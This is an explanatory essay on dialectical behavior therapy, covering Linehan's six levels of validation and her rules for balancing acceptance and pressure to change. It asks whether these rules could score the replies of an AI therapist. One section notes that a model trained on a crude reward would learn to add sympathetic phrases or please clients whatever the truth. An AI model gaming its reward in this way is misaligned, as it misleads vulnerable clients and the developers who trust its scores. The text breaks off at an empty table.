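# Validation and Pressure to Change in Dialectical Behavior Therapy, and Whether Its Rules Could Train an AI Therapist

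## What dialectical behavior therapy is and why it pairs acceptance with change

Dialectical behavior therapy (DBT) is a psychological treatment for people who cannot keep their emotions bearable, many of whom have injured themselves or attempted suicide. Marsha Linehan, a psychologist at the University of Washington, developed it from the late 1970s onward. Most of the research on it concerns borderline personality disorder, a diagnosis for people whose moods, relationships, impulses and sense of self remain unstable over years. To change behavior, DBT therapists use the methods of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which therapist and client identify current thoughts and habits and practice new ones. Linehan added methods for accepting clients as they are, some of which she took from Zen practice. Therapists are supposed to use both in the same session, and the word "dialectical" refers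 to the philosophical idea that two opposed positions can be combined into a third.

DBT has since become a standard treatment. Lawson and Farquharson (2025) note in *First do no harm* that England's health guidance body recommends it for borderline personality disorder. They also cite a review of 75 randomized trials in which DBT reduced self-harm overall, though most of the trials were small and at high risk of bias.

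### The two treatments that failed

When Linehan arrived at the University of Washington in 1977, she treated suicidal people with the CBT of the time. In the university's 2004 profile of her work, *Guiding People Out of Despair*, she recalls that it had not occurred to her that the treatment might fail. She also told the Association for Psychological Science's *Champions of Psychology* that when she began, she had never heard of borderline personality disorder, which turned out to be the disorder she was working with.

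Dimeff and Linehan (2001) write in *Dialectical Behavior Therapy in a Nutshell* that clients often experienced the pressure to change as invalidating. In DBT, invalidating someone means treating their real experience or reasonable response as wrong, trivial or unreal. Some clients withdrew from therapy, some attacked the therapist, and some went back and forth between the two.

So Linehan tried the opposite. In a video from the training platform Psychwire, she describes sessions in which she just listened and was kind and accepting, until a client asked whether she was going to help. Fassbinder, Schweiger and colleagues (2016) likewise report in *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* that clients became frustrated and angry and dropped out when therapists concentrated on solving problems, but were dissatisfied when therapists concentrated on acceptance, because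 their problems remained.

*Doing Dialectical Behavior Therapy* (Koerner, 2012), a guide for working therapists, explains why pushing for change and backing off to sympathize both hurt. A client who has repeatedly tried and failed to change takes the therapist's encouragement to mean that the therapist has no idea how hard this is, or blames the client's motivation or character. If the therapist then backs off and sympathizes, the client concludes that nothing will ever get better. Koerner gives the example of Mark, a software programmer who has seen many therapists over 15 years. When an earlier therapist pushed too hard, Mark missed the next session. When the therapist dropped the subject of change, Mark despaired, criticized the therapist as ineffective, and again missed the next session. A therapist who looked only at attendance could tell that something had gone wrong, but not whether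 to push less or more.

All of this came from trial and error in the clinic, and the evidence for its two halves is uneven. Dimeff and Linehan's list of early failures includes problems with pressure to change but not with acceptance. The evidence that acceptance failed is mostly Linehan's recollection and cases like Mark's. One small trial, listed in a table in Guilford Press' *What Is DBT?*, an excerpt from Linehan's 2015 skills manual, compared DBT with a validation-based treatment plus a 12-step group. Its participants were 23 women dependent on opiates, all of whom also received a substitute medication. Opiate use fell in both groups but rose again in the validation group over the last four months. That fits Linehan's account reasonably well, but the result concerns drug use and doesn't show whether the women felt that their therapists were ignoring their suffering.

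Linehan combined acceptance with change, though she had training only in change. She knew behavior therapy well but, by her own account, had no idea how to practice acceptance, which led her into almost 30 years of Zen training. In the therapy she developed, the therapist does both together rather than looking for a midpoint between being nice and being demanding. Koerner's example is a suicidal client, who may want to live and want to die at the same time. The therapist agrees without reservation that the client's life is unbearable and that the client needs a way out of it, then offers a different way out, which is to build a life the client would want to live. The agreement is validation because it tells the client that their response makes sense, for reasons that are true. The therapist doesn't praise the client or agree that suicide is the solution. The push for change also starts from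 the fact that the client's life is unbearable.

### The theory behind the treatment

Linehan also wanted a theory of how people come to be so easily hurt. In the Guilford Press chapter, she says it had to guide treatment, inspire compassion and fit the research data. Only the last requirement concerns whether the theory is right about the causes.

In Linehan's biosocial theory, the biological part is emotional vulnerability, which means that some people react to smaller triggers than others do, react more strongly, and take longer to calm down. The social part is an invalidating environment, usually a family, in which others respond erratically or dismissively to what a child feels and wants. In one of Linehan's examples, a child says she is thirsty, and the parent answers that she isn't, because she has just had a drink.

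In this theory, the child's emotional reactivity and the parents' invalidation make each other worse. Emotions are partly signals to other people. If a parent dismisses a child's distress, the child expresses it more strongly. The parent tries harder to shut it down, the child escalates again, and the parent often gives in. The child learns that moderate distress gets no response and extreme distress sometimes works, and because it works only sometimes, the habit is hard to lose. An exceptionally reactive child also wears out parents who would have coped well with a calmer one, and so draws more invalidation from them. The child also learns to dismiss their own emotions. Koerner describes adults who have become afraid of their natural reactions because those reactions used to bring on scorn.

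Linehan grants that parents need some invalidation to teach self-control. She cites estimates that 60 to 75 percent of people with borderline personality disorder have histories of childhood trauma, but concedes that researchers do not know whether the trauma contributes to the disorder or whether both result from the same family circumstances. According to Koerner, Linehan emphasizes invalidation rather than trauma because many people with the diagnosis report no sexual abuse, and many victims of abuse never develop the disorder.

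If the theory is roughly right, both of the early failures make sense. To a client who has heard for years that their reactions are wrong, a therapist who presses for change sounds like one more person saying so. A therapist who offers only acceptance is like a parent who warmly agrees that the thirsty child must be thirsty and then does nothing, even though she was asking for a drink. In Linehan's picture of a good family, the parent who believes the child gets her one. DBT therapists use the term functional validation for responding with action, such as starting work on the problem that the client wants solved.

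### How the treatment runs

Standard DBT has four parts. The client sees an individual therapist once a week for about 50 minutes. The client also attends a weekly skills group, which Fassbinder and colleagues describe as a class of about eight patients and two trainers that lasts around two and a half hours. Trainers teach mindfulness (attention to the present moment without judging it) and ways to tolerate distress, which lean toward acceptance. They also teach ways to regulate emotions and deal with other people, which lean toward change. Linehan moved this teaching out of the individual session because she found that she could not run a lesson plan while a client was talking about wanting to die. Between sessions, clients can phone the individual therapist for coaching, typically for five to ten minutes, to help them use the skills when they need them.

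The fourth part is a consultation team, in which therapists meet, usually weekly. *Balanced therapy*, an MDedge article that Linehan co-wrote, repeats the description of the team as "therapy for the therapist." The team supports people who do exhausting work, and it also guards against a problem that Dimeff and Linehan list among the early failures, that clients unwittingly rewarded their therapists for bad treatment. A client who was attacking the therapist would stop as soon as the therapist moved from a frightening topic to a pleasant one. Another client might attempt suicide after a therapist refused to recommend a hospital stay that would have rewarded suicide threats. Therapists respond to rewards and punishments like everyone else, and a therapist who follows these ones will gradually drift toward harmful treatment. Colleagues who are not in the room have a better chance of noticing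 that drift.

In individual sessions, therapists follow a fixed order of priorities, at least in the first stage of treatment, when behavior is most out of control. Anything that threatens life comes first, including suicide attempts, self-injury and suicidal thoughts. Next comes behavior by either the client or the therapist that interferes with therapy, such as a client skipping sessions or a therapist arriving late or failing to return calls. Problems that ruin the client's quality of life, such as addiction, severe depression or homelessness, come third, and building skills comes fourth. Koerner adds that the top priority need not take up the most time.

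Lawson and Farquharson interviewed eight people about the negative effects of their DBT, and one recalled that staff had counted her crying as therapy-interfering behavior. The interviews don't show how often this happens, because the researchers sought out people with bad experiences. But her case does show how a therapist can invalidate a client by applying a rule that Linehan meant for both of them.

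Therapists use two tools, the diary card and the chain analysis, to apply these priorities in a session. Clients record the behaviors that the treatment targets on the diary card every day. *DBT*, a short outline of the treatment (Barrett, 2020), describes a session in which therapist and client review the card, pick the highest-priority target on it, and then carry out a chain analysis of that target, looking for solutions along the way.

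A chain analysis reconstructs one episode step by step. Koerner's client Marie, who had a history of near-lethal suicide attempts, left a difficult session with a crisis plan. That afternoon she told the doctor who managed her medication that she was not sure she could keep to it, and he sent her straight to an emergency room. She took an overdose on the way. In a chain analysis, Marie and her therapist would go through the afternoon link by link, identifying what she felt when the doctor decided on the hospital, what she told herself, what she did next, and what the overdose changed for her in the short run. At each link they would look for something that could have gone differently, then use those alternatives as material for practice.

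### Training a model on a score

A conversational AI model writes a reply piece by piece, and picks each piece according to probabilities that it calculates from the conversation so far. Developers first set those probabilities by training the model to predict very large amounts of existing text. Afterward they adjust them with a score. The model writes a reply, a scorer gives the reply a number, and the training procedure makes replies of that sort more or less likely. In its simplest form the adjustment is

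change in log p(reply | conversation) ∝ score − average score

so a reply becomes more probable if it scores better than the model usually does, and less probable if it scores worse. The score is the training signal, or reward. It can come from a person, from a second model that developers have fitted to people's past judgments, or from a model that checks the reply against written criteria. Whatever the source, training raises the number and nothing else. If the number goes up whenever a reply contains a sympathetic phrase, developers will get a model that puts a sympathetic phrase in every reply, whether or not it is true of the client.

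An AI therapist could be scored at very different times. A turn is one reply by the therapist or the client, and a scorer could grade each of the therapist's turns as it occurs, with or without seeing the earlier ones. A scorer could instead give a complete session a single grade, which the training procedure would credit to every reply in the session. Or the developers could wait months and base the score on what happened to the client, such as whether she injured herself again.

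That last figure is the one that matters, and it is by far the hardest to learn from. Suppose a session contains 40 therapist replies, and each independently affects how the session goes by a similar amount. One reply then accounts for a fortieth of the variation in the session's grade. A year of weekly sessions contains about 2,000 replies, so one reply accounts for a two-thousandth of the variation in the outcome, and less once other events in the client's life are counted. Outcomes are also scarce. The first DBT trial, as the MDedge article describes it, followed 47 women through a year of treatment and assessed them every four months.

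Per-turn scores avoid this difficulty, provided someone knows what a good turn is. The easiest guide would be the client's next reaction, but the early history of DBT shows the risk of relying on it. A model trained to please clients from one turn to the next would be like a therapist who changes the subject to escape a client's attack, except that the model would have no consultation team to notice.

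DBT is a plausible place to look for a better guide because Linehan described what therapists should do in unusual detail, including six levels of validation and advice on when to validate and when to push. Dimeff and Linehan ask for the balance between acceptance and change within "each treatment interaction," which a scorer could perhaps check in a short stretch of talk. Other features of the treatment may make a short stretch hard to score. Linehan designed DBT around flexible principles rather than a script, and on her dialectical view, analyzing one part of a system is of limited value unless the analysis relates that part to the whole. A kind and accurate reply about a client's job may be the wrong reply if this morning's diary card records self-injury that nobody has mentioned yet. The question is whether a scorer could use DBT's rules to score a single therapist reply, reading as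 much of the earlier conversation as necessary, so that the score rises only when the therapy gets better.

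## Linehan's six levels of validation

Scoring whether a therapist has validated a client requires a definition that separates validation from sympathy and agreement. Linehan gave her fullest definition in "Validation and Psychotherapy," her chapter in *Empathy Reconsidered* (1997), edited by Arthur Bohart and Leslie Greenberg. Her *DBT Skills Training Manual* (2015) still refers readers to that chapter for a thorough discussion.

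Koerner traces validation to the client-centered therapy of Carl Rogers, who thought that people change when a therapist deeply understands and accepts them. She defines DBT's version as empathy plus communicating that the client's perspective is valid in some way. An empathic therapist understands how the world looks to the client, and one who validates also tells or shows the client that it makes sense to see it that way, which is a claim about the client that can be false.

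### What makes a response valid

In Linehan's chapter, a response can be valid because of its antecedents, which are the facts of the person's past or present that led to it or justify it. It can also be valid because of its consequences, if it helps the person reach their own goals. A response can be valid in one way but not the other, so a therapist who calls it valid has to know in which way it is.

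Self-injury is the standard example. Swales and Heard, two psychologists who train DBT therapists, judge it differently depending on what they compare it with:

| What the therapist compares self-injury with | Is it valid? |
|---|---|
| The client's past learning | Yes, if she has learned no other way to bring down extreme emotion |
| Her present surroundings | Yes, if the people around her respond to legitimate needs only when she harms herself |
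| Her immediate goal of feeling less distress | Yes |
| Her long-term goal of becoming stable and in control | No |

A therapist can say any of the first three things to a client without approving of self-injury. The fourth gives the therapist and client a reason, based on the client's own goals, to work on stopping it.

In Linehan's account, whether a client's response is valid doesn't depend on what the therapist says about it. The therapist looks for what is valid and reports it, so Linehan forbids therapists to validate the invalid. If a dangerously thin client says she is fat, for example, the therapist can truthfully say that the client feels fat and that the feeling is horrible to live with. But a therapist who agreed that she is fat would be telling her something false that could contribute to her death.

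The prohibition also fits the biosocial theory, though the theory is easy to misread as a demand for endless validation. Koerner describes good parents as validating the child's responses that are effective and make sense, and invalidating the ones that don't. The child learns from the difference which of her reactions to trust. A therapist who validated everything would be as useless a guide as a parent who dismissed everything, because neither's response would depend on what the client or child had felt or done.

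A therapist who follows this rule seldom has to stay silent, because DBT assumes that some part of every response is valid, however destructive the response looks. The skill is in naming the right part. Koerner's client Mark, the programmer, loses his contract, hides at home, and puts his mail into a drawer unopened. His shame makes sense, and so does his wish to avoid anything that brings it on, but leaving the mail unopened won't help him keep a place to live. A therapist can truthfully tell him "I can see why you'd dread those envelopes" but not "It's fine to leave them." The two replies are close enough in tone that a careless reader might score them alike.

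### How validation differs from praise

Unlike praise, validation doesn't imply that the client has done well by somebody's standard, so a therapist can validate her even when she has done badly. Suppose a client cancels a job interview because she had a panic attack in the same building the week before. Her therapist can say that anyone would dread going back there so soon, without giving her credit for canceling or judging whether she should have gone.

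Even praise can invalidate a client. Koerner describes a pattern that DBT therapists call apparent competence, in which clients hide their distress so well that others see almost none of it, even though the client may believe that she has practically screamed. If she says in a flat voice that she got through the week, and the therapist congratulates her on coping so well, he implies that she isn't distressed. Palo Alto University's *Validation in DBT*, a summary for clinicians, lists other things that therapists mistake for validation, including simply trying to make the client feel better, agreeing with whatever the client says, and recasting what the client says as something positive.

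Koerner also warns against treating validation only as a way to make pressure to change easier to accept. In her view, it can produce powerful change by itself, because it lowers the physical arousal that invalidation normally causes and lets more useful emotions come up. This proposed mechanism has less support than her confidence suggests. According to *The who and what of validation*, a 2022 report of an experiment, researchers had done little to investigate how or why validation works.

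### Listening, reflecting and guessing

Linehan sorted validation into six levels and advised therapists to use the highest level possible. The lower levels concern whether the therapist has understood the client, and the higher ones concern whether the client's response is justified.

Level 1 is listening with complete awareness. The therapist pays attention to what the client says and does, and tries not to fill in the rest with his own expectations. A therapist can easily fail at this when a client shows apparent competence. In one of Koerner's examples, a client says "That really bothered me" in a matter-of-fact voice. Listeners tend to believe a person's manner over their words when the two conflict, so the therapist concludes that the client is basically all right. A therapist at level 1 notices the mismatch and doesn't assume that the client is all right.

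Linehan's later manual ties this to mindfulness. She wants people to have a firm foundation in mindfulness before they learn to validate, since validating requires observing and describing something without adding to it. Level 1 leaves few traces in a transcript. A reader can sometimes infer that the therapist was listening when a reply picks up a detail that an inattentive person would have missed, but much good listening happens while the therapist is silent.

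Level 2 is accurate reflection. The therapist restates what the client has communicated in words the client would accept. If a client says of someone, "She hates me," the therapist might answer, "You feel sure that she hates you." This shows that he has understood the client's belief, without disputing it or agreeing with it, since he may have no idea what the other woman feels.

Such a reply counts as validation even if the client's belief is wrong, because it acknowledges her certainty, which is real whatever the other woman feels. That has some value for someone who grew up hearing that she wasn't thirsty when she was. The wording also avoids presenting the belief as fact, so the therapist and client can later ask how she knows. If the therapist had said, "How awful that she hates you," he would have accepted the belief as fact and left no room for that question.

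Palo Alto University describes reflection as restating what the client said without parroting, distorting or adding to it. These aims are in tension because any rewording risks changing the meaning. Still, reflection is the easiest level for an outsider to check, because the transcript contains both the client's words and the therapist's version, usually a line apart.

At level 3, the therapist puts into words something the client has not said. For example, after Mark's landlord asks him to move out, he spends the day in bed and then sits silent in therapy while his therapist tries to get him to solve the problem. The therapist might instead say, "I wonder if you're so ashamed about this that even talking about it feels unbearable." If the guess is right, Mark learns that another person could work out his feeling from the situation alone, which suggests that the feeling isn't bizarre. The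 therapist has also said what he couldn't say himself, and people who have learned to fear their natural reactions may need someone else to voice them first.

The unspoken thing is often an emotion beneath the one the client expresses. In Palo Alto University's example, a client expresses anger without realizing that she is angry because she is sad or hurt. A therapist who responds only to the anger reflects it accurately but misses the more important sadness or hurt.

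Linehan warns that this level can also do serious harm, because a therapist can force a false interpretation on a client. The clients who most need someone to name their feelings are often those who least trust their own account of them. When a therapist tells such a client that she is really angry, she may abandon her correct belief that she is frightened. If she objects and the therapist treats the objection as further proof, he is doing what the parent did with the thirsty child.

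Motives are especially risky to guess at because it is easy to infer them from results. After her overdose, Koerner's client Marie ended up in a state hospital for 72 hours of observation, but that doesn't show she took the pills to get there. Koerner rejects a similar inference when she says that the low lethality of Marie's attempt doesn't prove she had no real wish to die. Koerner also notes that people who see a client cope one day and fail the next may attribute the failure to manipulation and become less willing to help.

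Palo Alto University advises phrasing the guess as a question and being willing to be wrong. This is sensible and makes it easier for the client to disagree, but it doesn't make her agreement reliable. A client who has spent her life deferring to other people's versions of her feelings may accept a wrong guess as readily as a right one, so scoring level 3 replies by whether the client agrees would reward some of the mistakes Linehan worried about.

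### Causes in the past and reasons in the present

At levels 4 and 5 the therapist goes beyond understanding the client and tells her that her response makes sense. The two levels differ in why it makes sense.

Level 4 validates behavior by its causes. Everything a person does has causes in her history, her biology or what has just happened to her, and given all of them she could hardly have done otherwise. Koerner gives the example of a boy who has practiced indoors all spring for his first dive off a 10-meter platform. At the competition he walks to the edge, looks down, and freezes. He wants to dive more than anything, but his friends aren't joking around beside him and no coach is talking him through it, so he is afraid. Koerner says he is exactly where he should be, because everything required to make him freeze has happened. This doesn't mean freezing was a good idea. Something has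 to change for him to dive, and a coach who understands why he froze has a better idea of what.

Palo Alto University makes the same reservation in its version of level 4, where a behavior is understandable given the client's past but not necessarily acceptable or effective. Its example is a client who cuts herself when overwhelmed. The therapist can say this makes sense because cutting has made her feel less overwhelmed before.

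At level 5 the therapist says that the client's response is reasonable in the present circumstances. Linehan illustrates how this differs from level 4 with the example of a friend who survived a rape in an alley. You suggest a shortcut through a dark alley, and she refuses because she is afraid. Saying "Of course you're afraid, after what happened to you" is level 4. It is kind and true, but it places the reason for her fear in her rather than in the alley. Saying "Of course. Dark alleys are dangerous, let's go around" is level 5, because it treats her fear as a sound judgment about the alley that someone without her history might share.

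The same choice comes up inside therapy, for example when a therapist forgets to make a promised phone call and the client is angry. He could say that it's natural for her to feel abandoned when her parents so often let her down. This level 4 reply might be true, but here it invalidates her, because she is angry about the phone call and the reply treats her reasonable complaint as a symptom. A level 5 reply would be "I said I'd call and I didn't."

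A level 5 reply is true only if the present facts support it. If the shortcut is a busy, well-lit street that the friend avoids because it reminds her of the alley, telling her that it's dangerous would be false and would leave her with fewer places she can go. The best true reply is then at level 4, telling her that her fear makes complete sense after what happened and that this street is safe. Linehan's advice to validate at the highest possible level has to mean the highest level at which the therapist's claim is true, or it would contradict her rule against validating the invalid.

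That makes transcripts hard to score. "Of course you're afraid, that street is dangerous" is validation only if the street is dangerous, and the scorer can't tell that from the sentence alone. A level 4 reply has to be supported by the client's history, which she may have described months earlier. Earlier conversations can supply some of these facts, but often only as the client described them, and she may be wrong about the street too.

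Summaries of level 5 sometimes define it more narrowly than Linehan did. Palo Alto University explains it as normalizing, or telling the client that her response is typical of what anyone would feel or do. Being typical is one good reason to call a response reasonable, but Linehan also considers whether the response works. In the place that Swales and Heard imagine, where staff or family attend to legitimate needs only after self-injury, hurting oneself is an effective way to get care, though few people would call it typical. A therapist could validate the client's reading of her surroundings at level 5 while saying plainly that self-injury harms her too much. A scorer who equated level 5 with normality would miss that reply, and might accept "everyone feels that way" about something that most people never feel.

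### Treating the client as an equal

At level 6, radical genuineness, the therapist treats the client as he would any capable adult he respects, whereas at the lower levels he validates a particular feeling, belief or action. Palo Alto University describes the manner as not condescending, not bound by rules, and not "fragilizing," which means treating someone as though she might break.

This is why confrontation can count as validation. Koerner mentions a client who yells at a case worker, walks out of the interview, and so never completes the application for the housing she needs. She ends up in a homeless shelter, where reminders of a past rape set off daily flashbacks and panic. If her therapist had spent a session just after the interview only sympathizing about how rude the case worker was, he would have been pleasant, but he would have treated her as if she could do nothing about her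 situation. A good friend would probably have said, "You need that apartment more than you need to be right about her. How are you going to get back in there?" The bluntness is a compliment because it assumes she can act.

A therapist who keeps back bad news, softens every disagreement, or never asks for anything difficult shows the client that he thinks she can't cope. She may well notice, because people who have learned to expect invalidation are alert to small signs of it. An unspoken message is also hard to dispute. Koerner says DBT therapists agree to hold several assumptions, including that the relationship is one between equals and that clients need to do better, try harder or be more motivated to change. At level 6, the equality is part of the reason for saying that clients need to do better, even though it seems a hard thing to say about people in great pain.

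Blunt confrontation counts as level 6 only if the therapist sees the client's real limits as clearly as her strengths. Koerner's example of apparent competence shows why. A therapist who has watched a client handle a tense meeting on Tuesday may tell her sharply on Thursday that she can manage a phone call. If she can't that day, because her abilities rise and fall with her emotions, he has invalidated her, like the people who call her lazy. The same remark might have been radically genuine on Tuesday. Whether it validates her depends on what she can do at the time, which the therapist has to judge from everything he knows about her.

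This level also means that therapist replies can't be sorted cleanly into acceptance and pressure to change, because a reply like "How are you going to get back in there?" is both. A scoring system that allowed only one label per reply would lose the feature that Linehan considered the highest form of validation.

### Validating in words and in deeds

Functional validation needs no words, though the six levels can suggest that validation is a matter of finding the right ones. If your friend is afraid to walk down an alley, you validate her by taking the longer road with her, even if you say nothing. Telling her that of course she's afraid does her no good if you then set off down the alley.

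Koerner gives another example, in which two children get too rowdy over a board game. One only needs to hear "Settle down in there!" from the kitchen. The other has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and may need an adult to come in and coach him through each step, telling him to hand over the dice, then put his hands in his lap, then watch what the next player rolls. If the adult only called from the kitchen that she knew how hard it was for him to sit still, she would be saying something valid but leaving him stuck. By coming in and coaching him, she treats his difficulty as real, even if she never mentions it.

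Adult clients are in a similar position whenever they ask for something the therapist could provide. If Mark says he can't face the letters in his drawer, a therapist can reflect the dread, explain where it comes from, and agree that anyone might feel it. Or the therapist can say, "Bring them on Thursday and we'll open them here." That reply has no feeling words, so a scorer who counted sympathetic phrases would give it no credit. But by making the offer, the therapist accepts that Mark is frightened and can't do this alone, assumes that he can do it with help, and pushes him to change. The client who asked Linehan whether she was going to help may have wanted something like this.

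A therapist's actions have to pass the same test as his words, because they can also validate the invalid. If he changes the subject to escape a client's attack, he treats the anger as a good reason to stop, when it may only be a sign that the topic hurts. In a transcript, the only sign of this would be the missing topic.

A therapist's actions can also come much later than the words they should match. If a therapist apologizes for missing a call and then misses the next one, the apology sounded validating but was empty, and a scorer could not have known that from the apology alone.

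### Who decides whether a reply has validated the client

Linehan describes validation as a strategy that therapists use deliberately. Hadjiosif (2013), writing as a counseling psychologist in *From strategy to process*, considers validation consistent with the humanistic roots of his profession and values DBT's search for a grain of wisdom in every client communication. But he worries that a therapist who thinks of validation as a strategy for moving between acceptance and change might lose touch with validating clients while attending to process, meaning what is going on between therapist and client.

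His argument is about concepts, and Linehan's own scheme partly answers it, because level 6 rules out warmth that the therapist puts on for effect. But level 6 also makes the problem harder, since a therapist who acts radically genuine because the manual recommends it at that point isn't being radically genuine. Koerner asks for validation that is active, disciplined, precise and genuine, and a beginner may find that working on the first three qualities makes it harder to be genuine. A rating scale can list precise behaviors, but it is harder to see how a rater would establish that the therapist meant them.

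Under Linehan's definition, the recipient's judgment can't be the only test of validation, although Palo Alto University's summary says that the recipient ultimately determines whether something is validating. A client might wrongly believe that a neighbor is poisoning him. If one therapist tells him that he is right and should be on his guard, he feels deeply understood, but the therapist has validated the invalid. Another therapist might say that he must be terrified and that she wouldn't be able to sleep either if she believed that, without saying whether the poisoning is real. He may go home annoyed that she didn't take his side. If he rated how validated he felt by each therapist, the first would score higher.

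## The rules for when to validate and when to push

In her treatment manual, Linehan (1993) asks therapists to balance acceptance and change within each interaction as well as over time, so a therapist can get the balance wrong in one exchange even if the month looks balanced. The manual and her 1997 chapter on validation give rules for when to offer more validation, when to stop pushing for change, and when to hold validation back for a while.

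Several of the rules concern the validation-to-change ratio, or how much validation a client needs for each unit of pressure to change. This is a rough comparison because therapists can't measure pressure in units. A therapist can raise the ratio by validating more or by asking for a smaller change. If he asks for no change at all, he is only offering the sympathetic listening that led a client to ask Linehan whether she was going to help.

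### The rules and their reasons

Some of the reasons for these rules come from the biosocial theory, in which clients have learned to expect people to dismiss them. Other reasons come from the behavior therapy principle that an action's consequences affect how often a person repeats it.

1. Validate more at the start of therapy. The client has had no chance to find out whether this therapist takes her seriously, so she is likely to hear pressure as the criticism she already knows.
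2. Validate more when stress rises, whether it comes from the client's life or from the therapy. Koerner notes that strong arousal disrupts thinking as well as feeling, so a request the client could handle last week may be too much for her today.
3. Validate more on topics that are sensitive for this client. She may accept blunt advice about her budget and be unable to bear the same tone about her mother.
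4. Validate more with a client who withdraws than with one who fights back. Both may be equally hurt, but the one who argues stays in the conversation and lets the therapist know that something went wrong.
5. When the feeling of being invalidated is about to overwhelm a client, stop pushing and validate at once. She can't take in a solution in that state, and more pressure would confirm that the therapist doesn't understand.
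6. Return to change as soon as the validation has landed. The client still has the problem she came with.
7. When suicide is a near risk, switch between the two as often as every sentence. The client needs to act now to stay safe, and she may not act on the advice of someone who doesn't seem to grasp how bad things are.
8. Don't validate a client straight after a harmful behavior if validation is what keeps the behavior going. Comfort can reward self-injury even when nobody means it to.
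9. Validate small progress. A client who gets a warm response only for large successes may wait months for one, while her crises bring attention every time.

A client can meet several of these conditions at once. Someone in her second session who has just lost her job and is whispering about her father needs a lot of validation, and a therapist might ask her that day only to come back. A year later she may want brisk advice about work and still need gentleness about her father. The right ratio of validation to pressure changes with the topic and the day, so a therapist who uses one ratio for each client will often be wrong.

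The rule about withdrawing clients is easy to misapply. Loud clients may be in as much pain as quiet ones, and a therapist who mistakes anger for strength can press them too hard. With quiet clients, the therapist may drop a topic whenever they go silent, which lets them use silence to avoid it. Koerner's client Mark stopped talking when his therapist urged him to look for somewhere to live, but he did need housing. The therapist should still discuss it with him, and the extra validation should make that easier for him.

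### Validating and going back to change

Suppose a therapist asks a client to phone her landlord about a late payment. She stops talking and stares at the floor. He says, "I've just asked you to do the thing you've been dreading for three weeks, as if it were nothing." After a moment she says, "He shouts." The validation has worked, because she is talking again and has told him something he can use. He can now bring up the call again and suggest they write down what she'll say if the landlord shouts.

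If the therapist had mentioned the phone call again before the client had taken in his sympathy, she would probably have heard the sympathy as a formality. If he had kept sympathizing after she answered him, they might have spent the rest of the session on how frightening the landlord is without dealing with the late rent.

Therapists can also validate and push in the same reply. Shireen Rizvi, a psychologist who trained under Linehan, gives examples in the interview *BPD Series, Episode 3* (Rizvi and Rasol, 2026). Rizvi would tell a client who shuts down in sessions that this makes sense because other people have punished her for showing emotion. She would then say that it isn't working, because she can't help someone who is shut down, and that they have to find a way for the client to express herself. Her shortest example is "Self-harm works for you, and we need to get it to stop." If Rizvi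 said "but" instead of "and," the client could take the first half as a polite preface to the criticism.

A therapist speaking to someone in a suicidal crisis might alternate between validation and requests like this: "I believe you that this is unbearable. I want the pills out of your apartment before we hang up. I know you've got no energy for that. Can you ask your sister to come and get them while I stay on the line?" Each request directly follows an acknowledgment, and neither goes on for long.

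Much of this talk happens by phone. Chapman (2019) writes in *Phone Coaching in Dialectical Behavior Therapy* that a coaching call should be brief and directive, like a hockey coach's instructions to players on the bench for two minutes. Even in a suicidal crisis, a short call leaves little room for separate phases of sympathy and problem solving. Stephanie Vaughn, a psychologist who trains therapists in DBT, handles this by telling callers that their problem has gone on for a long time and that she and the caller are unlikely to fix it in ten minutes. She then asks whether they agree. In her training handout, *Introduction to Inter-Session Contact*, she reports that nobody has ever disagreed. Her approach acknowledges the size of the problem and narrows the call to getting through the evening.

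### When validation rewards the wrong thing

The Carlat Report's *Dialectical Behavior Therapy*, a primer for clinicians, explains that many clients have learned that hurting themselves is the only way to get help. Koerner describes a client who lived in a residential home with overworked staff and could get their attention only through extreme emotion and out-of-control behavior. The workers who responded probably meant to be kind, but together they taught her that asking calmly was useless.

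The contingency rule governs which responses should follow which behaviors. It exists because the same validation is more likely to reward a harmful act when given right after it than when given before it or the next day. The rule applies only if validation keeps the behavior going. If a client injures herself for the relief it brings, a therapist who becomes colder toward her takes away support without removing the reward.

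A therapist has to look at more than one episode to find out which is true. A chain analysis may show that a client's boyfriend came home early after she cut herself last Tuesday, but that could be a coincidence. If he has come home early after each of the last five episodes, and she rarely cuts when he is already there, his attention looks more like a reward. The therapist needs to check his own behavior in the same way, for example by noticing whether he is warmer in sessions after a crisis.

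Therapists can also offer validation without waiting for a crisis. The Carlat Report's *Using DBT Skills in Everyday Clinical Practice* notes that hospital patients who hear that the call button is only for emergencies may escalate until they have one. The article suggests that a nurse visit briefly every hour or so and offer validation each time, whatever the patient has been doing. It also advises offering voluntary hospital admission to people who use their safety plans well, even if they haven't harmed themselves. Vaughn applies the same thinking to phone calls. She lets clients contact her without a reason, because requiring one would make them more likely to produce a crisis.

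Therapists also encourage small progress. One client's calls to Vaughn had nearly all been unpleasant, so Vaughn asked for more good news than bad, such as a skill used well or something that had gone right that day. This rewarded the client for noticing successes and kept Vaughn from dreading the calls. Chapman mentions a stricter arrangement in which a client may call only after doing something client and therapist have agreed on, such as practicing a skill or submitting a job application.

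In sessions, the order of priorities has a similar effect. Rizvi imagines a client who harmed herself last week, says it's over, and wants to talk about a fight with a friend. The therapist says that the fight matters to her too, but they will have enough time for it only if the client isn't harming herself. This validates the client's concern for her friend and makes more time to talk about the friend a reward for a week without self-harm.

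One client's account supports the idea that sympathy after self-harm can be too easy. Ratnaweera, Hunt and Camp (2021), in *A Qualitative Evaluation of Young People's, Parents' and Carers' Experiences*, interviewed 18 adolescents who had completed DBT at a London clinic. Participant 14 recalled that a previous therapist had reacted to self-harm by asking what they could do better next time and moving on, which made self-harm seem "a little bit normal." In DBT every episode led to a chain analysis, and participant 14 thought that had helped them stop. The interview can't show whether the analysis helped because it took away an easy response, because it was tedious, or because it found the causes.

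The contingency rule can conflict with the rule about overwhelmed clients. Koerner's client Marie came to her third session saying that she had "completely lost it" at work. When the therapist asked what had happened, Marie jerked and kicked the coffee table, though Koerner says it wasn't clear whether she meant to. She flushed, went mute, curled up in the chair and began to bang her head on the armrest. She seemed overwhelmed, which called for validation at once. But if comfort had rewarded head-banging in the past, comforting her at that moment might make her more likely to do it again.

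The therapist got Marie to stop banging her head, and she then said quietly, "I just need to end this." This gave him a better moment to respond. He could stop the head-banging plainly and without much warmth, then give her his full attention as soon as she spoke. Telling someone about a wish to die is far safer than acting on it in secret, so it deserves a strong response. He would also have to find out how close she was to acting. Waiting perhaps half a minute would satisfy both rules, but waiting much longer would leave a desperate woman without support.

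### The client who cried in front of her boss

Linehan uses the example of a client who cried in front of her boss to show that a therapist must choose which part of a client's behavior to validate. Suppose the boss had read out her mistakes in a team meeting. The client cried, went back to her desk, and finished her work. Three days later she tells her therapist and calls herself pathetic. The therapist could reply in several ways.

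| What the therapist says | What he validates | Level | What he may strengthen |
|---|---|---|---|
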